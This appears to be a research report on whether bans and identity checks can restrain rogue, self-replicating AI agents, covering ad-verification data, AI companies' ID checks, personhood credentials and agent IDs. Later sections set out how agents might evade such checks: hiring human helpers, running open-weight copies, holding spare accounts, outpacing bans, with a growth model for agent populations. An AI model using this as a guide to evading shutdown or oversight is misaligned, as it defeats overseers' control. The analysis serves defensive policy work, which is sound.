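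Large falls can happen without universal verification. According to Meta's *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026), the rate at which users in Poland reported scam advertisements fell by 83% between July 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, Meta required proof of identity there only in certain situations, such as after suspicious behaviour. In August 2026 it announced that it would verify everyone who advertises financial services to Poles. Taiwan's fall was measured differently, but the Polish case makes it hard to credit verification with most of it. The 29% figure is a better guide to the effect of verification alone, and even that is the top of a range.

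Some of the remaining scams came from advertisers who had passed the check. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to volume, verified advertisers still produced a third of it. The comparison is also weak evidence that verification caused the difference, because fraudsters are presumably less willing to submit their details.

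The benefit was smaller worldwide than in Taiwan because Meta's systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. According to a March 2025 document, the harm would move along with the revenue. Staff concluded that Meta would mostly be relocating scams unless it enforced verification globally. A strict check at one hosting company would have the same weakness if an agent could go to a laxer one.

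Carrier Management reports that Meta estimated that verifying everyone would cost roughly $2 billion and might also reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss would be $7.9 billion on its 2024 revenue, about four times the cost of verification. Both amounts are much larger than a price of one dollar per check would suggest, though a company that verifies advertisers for Google had quoted at least $20 per check.

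Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) sets a target of earning 90% of the company's advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70%. When The Record asked why the target was not 100%, Meta answered that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It expects the remaining revenue to come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But because the target is a share of revenue, many small advertisers could remain unverified, and a fraudster can split a large budget among many small accounts.

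Knowing an advertiser's identity also achieves little if the company doesn't want to ban the advertiser. Fortune (2025) summarises Reuters' findings about advertising from China, where Meta works through agencies. More than 75% of spending on harmful advertising came from accounts that had special protections for Meta's partners. In late 2024 Meta reinstated 4,000 suspended agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, about half of it from advertisements that broke Meta's rules. Meta disputes Reuters' account of its motives and says that reducing scams is a priority.

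Regulators and some US lawmakers want platforms to do more to verify advertisers. In December 2026, an investigation found that millions of deceptive advertisements had been seen billions of times in the European Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* adds that the Commission wants Meta to strengthen its processes for knowing who is behind an advertisement. Meta rejects the findings. In the United States, IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* mentions a bill from members of both parties that would penalise platforms that fail to verify advertisers.

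### Identity checks at AI companies

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An updated privacy policy, effective from 8 July, covers these checks for free and paid consumer accounts. Users must show an original, physical document, not a scan, screenshot or digital identity card, and may also be asked for a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf must show a photo ID.

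ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will have to verify their identity. Anthropic's published ban totals can't be used to judge the checks, because the total for the first half of 2026 includes three months before the checks began and Anthropic doesn't separate people who failed verification from other banned users.

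Anthropic had already started verifying people's identities before the distillation campaigns of May to July 2026, so the campaigns give a rough idea of how far the checks reached. Most of the fraudulent accounts that Moonshot and Alibaba allegedly used were either never checked or passed the check. If every account had required a different person, Moonshot alone would have needed 5,380 people with acceptable documents. A large company might find that many, but it would have to tell a lot of people what it was doing, and it would need another person to replace each banned account.

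OpenAI's check for organisations is similarly limited in scope, so an agent that can do its work with a model the check doesn't cover would never need to pass it.

### Borrowed identities and hired helpers

Even when a check requires a real person, that person need not be the one who uses the account. North Korea has exploited this on a large scale to place its workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, where they earn money for the government.

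Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops running in her home so that employers would believe their new staff were in the United States. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to 102 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and deceived more than 300 companies, an average of more than four companies per identity. An employer that checks a name against official records can confirm that the person exists, but not whether somebody else has already used that name to get other jobs.

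OpenAI's June 2025 report describes accounts whose behaviour resembled these schemes, though the company could not establish where the users were. A core group automated résumé writing for invented applicants. It also used ChatGPT to draft material for recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops, which the group or its contractors would then operate remotely. The contractors used ChatGPT to answer application questions, including some during live interviews. OpenAI could not judge how many jobs they obtained.

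The two sources suggest that employers' checks did not keep these workers out, but they don't show how often the checks worked, because companies that turned an applicant away seldom appear in a prosecution. They also show that a determined group responded to identity checks by hiring helpers.

An AI agent could try the same thing. The core group dealt with its helpers remotely, which doesn't require a passport or a face, and it had already handed some of the writing to an AI model. A helper in the right country could pass a live face check and then hand over the account. The agent could pay for this if it had money. Otherwise it would have to trick people into doing it for free, for instance by posing as an employer.

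Helpers are also a weak point for the agent, because they can report it, keep the money or lose interest. After a ban, the service has the helper's real name, which may help investigators more than a disposable phone number would. Long prison sentences for helpers should also make new ones more expensive to recruit, at least among people who understand what they are being asked to do.

### Personhood credentials

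A service that only wants to stop people from returning after a ban needs to know whether an applicant is somebody it has already banned, but it doesn't need the applicant's name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that would let a service check this while keeping the holder anonymous.

Personhood credentials must meet two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the services share their records. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography, and they could do neither when it appeared.

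One way to build such a credential works as follows. The issuer, perhaps a government office, checks in person that the applicant exists and has no credential yet. It then certifies a secret key, k, which stays on the applicant's phone. When the holder registers with a service s, the phone computes a pseudonym

n = F(k, s)

where F is a function that nobody can practically run backwards to find k. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a certified key produced the pseudonym without revealing which key.

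A key always produces the same pseudonym at a given service, so a banned holder who registers again gets the banned pseudonym back. The key produces a different pseudonym at another service, and the two services can't match them. This scheme resembles the certified names that Friedman and Resnick suggested in 2001.

Under this scheme, one person may still be able to get five accounts if a service accepts credentials from five issuers. Holders can lend or sell their credentials, as some people already do with their identities. The credential shows only that a person once obtained it, so an agent may be using it. Adler and colleagues see a use for that, because an agent could show that it acts for a real person without identifying them. A ban for the agent's misbehavior would apply to that person's credential, which would give people a good reason to be careful about lending theirs.

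World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses a version of the idea, issuing a credential to people who let a device scan their irises. But in the checks they describe in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for documents and selfies. Anthropic doesn't even accept government-issued digital identity cards, so an anonymous digital credential would be a considerable change.

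### Registered identities for agents

Services could ask agents to identify themselves instead of asking people to prove that they are people. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. *How to Count AIs* would go further and tie each agent to a registered company. A service that received such an identifier could ban every account the company's agents held.

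An operator who wants to hide will leave out the agent's identifier. A service would therefore have to restrict everyone who has neither an identifier nor some proof of being a person, so people would again need identity checks. Without that restriction, identifiers would mostly help services deal with operators who were willing to be found. They would still be useful, since an honest but careless company may run an agent that does damage.

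Cloudflare's arrangement, in which Stripe vouches for an agent's user, comes closest to this in practice, but it doesn't identify the agent. If one user runs several agents, the account alone doesn't show which of them misbehaved.

### Objections to stronger checks

Strict checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a service rejects. Anthropic accepts documents from "most countries" but refuses temporary paper ones, which could exclude someone whose passport is being renewed. A service can exclude fewer people by requiring documents only for its riskier features and letting unverified users keep accounts with low limits. Banned operators could also open these accounts, but the low limits make each one worth less.

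A mistaken ban also does more harm when identity checks are strong. Today, someone who wrongly loses an account can usually open another. If each person could have only one account, they would be shut out of the service until an appeal succeeded. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in six months, so a provider that limited people to one account would need a much better appeals process than a provider that lets them register again.

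Identity checks also threaten the anonymity that matters to people such as dissidents and victims of abuse. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that some honest advertisers stay away because they distrust what platforms do with personal data. Platforms could make verification optional and let other users decide how much weight to give it. Meta, for example, has begun offering a free "Facebook Verified" badge. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, welcome it as proof that a platform can offer free verification, but argue that it falls short and that Ofcom should set objective standards for how robust such a scheme must be. An optional badge doesn't stop a banned user from returning without one. Personhood credentials would protect anonymity better, provided the issuers are honest and people trust them.

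The strongest practical objection to checking identity documents is that somebody has to store them. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about a few vendors holding too much identity data, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over privacy risks. Gadget Review points out that Anthropic's vendor also collects a template of the user's facial geometry. If that template is stolen, the user can't change their face the way they could change a password.

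Anthropic says that the vendor holds the documents and selfies, that the data is encrypted in transit and in storage, and that Anthropic does not train models on it. Keeping copies out of Anthropic's systems gives thieves one fewer place to steal them from, but it doesn't protect users if the vendor is breached. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had broken into a contractor and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had submitted them to prove their age. Such breaches can also weaken identity checks, because an impostor can use the exposed documents to apply in somebody else's name.

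## Whether evidence from human-run accounts carries over to AI agents

Nearly all the evidence on bans comes from accounts run by people or by software that people control. Agents registered accounts in the 2026 incidents, but AISI describes no agent that replaced an account after a suspension. Any forecast of how bans would affect agents therefore depends on how closely agents resemble the human operators in the data.

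### METR's threat model and later work

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. It considers agents that run their own copies of a model, earn money and use it to buy computing power for more copies, all without human control. METR found no obstacle that it thought would reliably stop them. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market for email fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers. It thought agents might struggle to buy processors without a legal identity, but could probably get past basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks. METR expected the authorities to miss most of the places where the agents were running if the agents were competent at hiding.

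*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that such agents could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. It cites METR for what the agents could do, so it adds little independent support.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives more reason to think account checks could constrain AI agents. It found that models could already do many of the tasks needed to replicate themselves, and that the remaining gaps were mostly in passing identity checks, setting up copies that keep running, and getting past realistic security. A host's account rules are meant to make the first two difficult.

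The second gap has narrowed since. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, says that copying onto outside machines "remains out of reach" for AI models, but it cites a test from 2025. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported that an open-weight model spread across four servers on three continents in under three hours. The researchers had deliberately made the servers vulnerable, and the model broke into them instead of renting them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent could pass a host's sign-up checks, though it suggests that an agent might sometimes avoid them.

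Other work covers agents that fund themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent partly by its ability to get and spend enough resources to keep running "without a fixed human sponsor". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Some survived and others died out under market pressure, so running out of money can end an agent that nobody has banned. However, people launched the project, so its agents did not have to start with nothing.

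In *AI 2027*, a fictional timeline named after the scenario it departs from, Ånestrand (2025) imagines about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. Governments then require cloud companies to check their customers thoroughly. This hinders the agents, but many get past the checks by hacking or by getting people to help through payment, persuasion or deception. The numbers are invented and are not evidence that this would happen. The story is useful mainly for identifying human help as a way around a strict check.

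### Where agents might do better

An agent's labour is cheaper than a person's, but bulk sellers of accounts already use little human labour. In the May 2026 tests, the open-weight models ran on hardware that rents for $1 to $8 an hour. At those rates, the roughly 7 to 24 hours that the PyPI agent took to get an account and publish its package would have cost $7 to $192, though that agent ran on a different model that may well cost more. Twitter accounts registered by sellers' software once sold for a median of 4 cents. Cheaper labour is therefore most likely to matter at sign-ups that a simple program can't complete and that would otherwise need a person. There is evidence that agents can complete some of these sign-ups, but nobody has shown that this makes replacement accounts cheaper in bulk.

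Agents can also start replacing a banned account immediately. A Wikipedia evader who kept returning at the typical pace would have a working account about 42% of the time. If an agent's accounts lasted as long but it needed only five hours to replace each one, it would have a working account 94% of the time. The five hours are conjecture, because the incidents don't include a measurement of how quickly an agent recovers from a ban. With replacement that fast, the Wikipedia data would badly underestimate how often an agent has a working account. Commercial resellers are a better comparison because they already replace accounts routinely.

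An agent can run as many copies as it can pay for, and all of them can register at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government report, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. This is evidence that a few people can register many agents where registration is easy. It doesn't show that the agents could have passed a phone check, and human operators have long held thousands of accounts too.

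The best-supported advantage is that an agent running on an open-weight model needs no account with a model provider. The May tests used several models that anyone can download, the smaller of which ran on a single rented processor. Human operators also use such models, as in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but they can think without one. An agent running its own copy also sends no requests that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could investigate.

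People and AI agents also differ in whether they can be punished. Some people presumably stop after a ban because they fear prosecution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI can't be sanctioned or held accountable, so a ban on an agent without a sponsor deters it only if it cares about losing the account.

On the other hand, a banned person usually wants something the account provided, while an agent may have no wish to keep running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites AISI's finding that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though no model spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations. That finding predates the 2026 incidents, in which agents did go beyond their tests, but to finish a task rather than to keep themselves running.

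### Where agents might do worse

Copies of one agent may behave alike, which could make their accounts easier to link. There is no direct evidence of this, only some suggestive cases. Twitter's sweep worked because the sellers' software filled in forms in recognisable ways, and one Mythos 5 agent put the same file into 145 repositories.

But the May tests point the other way. Across runs, the agents used different methods to move their files and set up each copy differently, and the researchers list this variety among the obstacles to detection. Unlike a person's script, which repeats the same steps exactly, a language model given the same task twice often does it differently.

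Even if agents running on the same model behaved alike, a service would also find it hard to use that likeness to single out a rogue operator. Suppose 10,000 honest customers and one rogue operator all run agents on the same model. Recognising the model's typical behaviour would flag all of them, and the service would still need a shared payment card, address or purpose to identify the rogue operator.

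There is better evidence that lacking money and legal identity puts agents at a disadvantage. The PyPI agent looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and found none. Payment firms may also become stricter about agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks to identify the legal person ultimately behind an agent and whoever can pause it or revoke its permissions. An agent with no sponsor couldn't honestly name either. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host, but an agent running on its own has no comparable issuer, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

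This disadvantage is largest at the start, because an agent that has earned some money can pay for verifications or helpers. An agent that a person launches with a funded wallet never faces it.

The last disadvantage is that an agent that wants to keep running needs hosting, email and payment accounts that last, whereas a spammer can discard an account after ten minutes. The high survival rates of cheap, unused Twitter accounts and the short lifetimes of mass-registered Facebook accounts are both poor guides to how long an agent's accounts would last. The most useful figure would be how long a hosting account lasts when an agent uses it, but the incidents don't provide it.

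### An agent that needs three accounts at once

Needing several accounts makes an agent more fragile than any single lifetime suggests. Suppose it needs a server, an email address and a payment account, which last 30, 30 and 10 days on average. If each faces a constant risk of a ban, independent of the others, the risks add up, and the mean time to the first loss is

1/(1/30 + 1/30 + 1/10) = 6 days

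The payment account is the first to be lost 60% of the time. Doubling its lifetime would raise the six days to 8.6, while doubling the server's would raise them only to about 6.7.

If each replacement account takes a day to arrange, the agent has all three accounts 85% of the time (30/31 × 30/31 × 10/11). The share is 97% if each replacement takes five hours and 49% if it takes five days.

Spare accounts help more. The table assumes that a spare is as likely to be banned as the account it backs up, and that replacing any lost account takes one day on average.

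| Accounts held | Mean time until the agent first lacks something it needs | Share of time with everything working |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 6 days | 85% |
| One of each and a spare payment account | 12 days | 93% |
| Two of each | 52 days | 99% |

With twice as many accounts, the agent runs nearly nine times as long before its first interruption, because it now stops only if both accounts of the same kind fail within about a day of each other. This depends on quick replacement. With two accounts of each kind and no replacements, the agent would last only about 12 days.

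These results assume that bans are independent, and linking accounts removes that independence. Suppose the companies share information and, once every 60 days on average, ban all of the agent's accounts at once, including spares. For an agent with one account of each kind, the mean time to an interruption falls only from 6 days to 5.5. For an agent with two of each, it falls from 52 days to 28. Buying more spares can't raise the mean above 60 days.

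Even occasional linking between accounts would make complete outages much more frequent. Suppose the agent runs a copy of itself on each of two hosts, and consider only its server accounts. If bans are independent and each account takes one day to replace, both copies would be down together once every 495 days on average. If one ban in ten also removes the other account, this would happen every 123 days.

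A ban can most clearly do more to an agent than to a human operator when it shuts down the agent's only server. A person who loses an account can open another, but an agent that is no longer running can't arrange a replacement. It stays down indefinitely, rather than for the one day assumed above, unless another copy or a person restarts it.

### Three ways to run an agent

How much each ban matters depends on where the agent's reasoning takes place and who can rescue it.

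| Account banned | Agent using a provider's API | Agent with downloaded weights on rented servers | Agent with a human accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Stops its reasoning unless it has another account or model | No effect | The accomplice can open another or switch models |
| Server host | Stops that copy, though its files are tiny and easy to restart elsewhere | Stops that copy, and a new one needs costly hardware | The accomplice can rent again or use a machine at home |
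| Payment firm | Stops it when prepaid services run out | The same, but sooner, because hardware costs more | Serious mainly if the firm also bans the accomplice by name |
| Social network or code repository | Costs it reach or tools | The same | The same |

A March 2026 post, *Personality self-replicators*, examines agents of the first kind. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act over long periods. Only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, so an agent can copy itself to another server in seconds. The agent uses the language model through a provider's API.

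The provider therefore has a lot of control over the agent, and it can search the requests for signs of a runaway agent. According to the post, such an agent can be switched to another provider, but in March only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long. With so few suitable providers, coordinated bans might work. An agent that uses a stolen API token is harder to cut off, since the provider has to notice that the requests don't come from its customer.

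An agent that runs on downloaded weights doesn't need a model provider, which makes the host more important. The largest open-weight model in the May tests took up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much as the OpenClaw files, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. But hosts have trouble recognising these agents because their customers routinely transfer and run large models. A host that acts only on complaints won't act against an agent that does no noticeable harm to anyone.

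Renting a server costs an agent more than replacing banned accounts. At $1 to $2 an hour, a server costs $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. If the host bans one account every 30 days and a replacement costs $50, bans add between 3% and 7% to the bill. An agent on a hacked machine pays no rent and has no hosting account to lose. But the machine's owner can shut it down, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says that few servers on the internet have suitable processors.

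The evidence from human-run accounts applies most directly when an AI agent has a human accomplice, because the case is then again about people. The accomplice could be an owner who collects the profits, an enthusiast, or someone who thinks he is working for a company. If the agent's accounts are banned, he loses some time and money, as any operator would. Bans tied to his identity documents hurt more, and so does the prospect of prison, as the North Korean cases suggest.

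Accomplices may not be scarce. *Personality self-replicators* mentions one developer who wants to release self-replicating agents. In Ånestrand's scenario, most of the money-making agents start with resources from the people who deployed them.

### Few and short-lived, or only taxed

Someone who expects bans to keep such agents rare can accept that a determined agent will sometimes get a new account. The argument is about whether the population can grow. Suppose a ban on its server ends a copy, and each copy spends everything it earns beyond its running costs on starting new ones. If it earns a surplus of s dollars a day, lives L days on average, and a new copy costs K dollars in accounts and preparation, it leaves behind

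R = sL/K

successors. Above 1 the population grows, and below 1 it dies out, even though no single ban is decisive.

Take a copy that pays $36 a day for hardware and earns $40, with K at $50. If it lives 30 days, R is 2.4. If bans cut its life to ten days, R is 0.8, and the agents disappear. (The incomes are invented.)

Surpluses are likely to be thin. Anyone can legally rent the same open-weight model that a rogue agent runs on, so a rogue agent selling honest work competes with the same model run by people who have bank accounts and contracts. *Personality self-replicators* argues that agents can undercut human workers because they can work for much less, but competition between agents should push the price of that work down towards the cost of the hardware. The post also reports that many attempts by agents to fund themselves fail, and that it is hard to tell which of the claimed successes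 are real. Fraud may pay better, but victims complain, and complaints lead to bans. A larger population of agents also leaves more traces and gives services more chances to link its accounts.

The opposing view is that agents would treat bans as an expense, as resellers do. If the copy in the example earned $100 a day through fraud, its surplus would be $64, and R would be 12.8 even with a ten-day life. To bring R below 1, hosts would have to ban each copy within 19 hours on average. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. That is a different task, but it suggests hosts might not act that quickly. An agent also needs only one willing host, just as the PyPI agent needed only one email provider. If copies kept their money, accounts and methods separate, each sweep would catch only some of them.

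The history of computer viruses gives this view some support. *Personality self-replicators* describes a joint operation against the Emotet malware in 2021, in which police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year. But it had human operators, so the comparison fits an agent with human accomplices better than one acting alone.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are combining defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need, because no single switch could turn off a system that runs on many computers. Hosting and payment bans would be part of such a combination. They could matter there without being sufficient alone, because anything else that reduces an agent's income or lifetime also lowers R in the formula. A ban that would only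 slow growth by itself might therefore stop it when combined with better fraud detection.

The case for bans is currently strongest for agents that depend on a few model providers and have no money of their own, and weakest for agents that run on downloaded weights and have either a criminal income or a human partner. Most of the uncertainty is about L and s, and tests could reduce it. *Personality self-replicators* suggests checking whether an agent can open an account with a host, pay for it and keep itself running there for a week. If the testers also closed the account halfway through, they would learn whether the agent can replace it and how long that takes.
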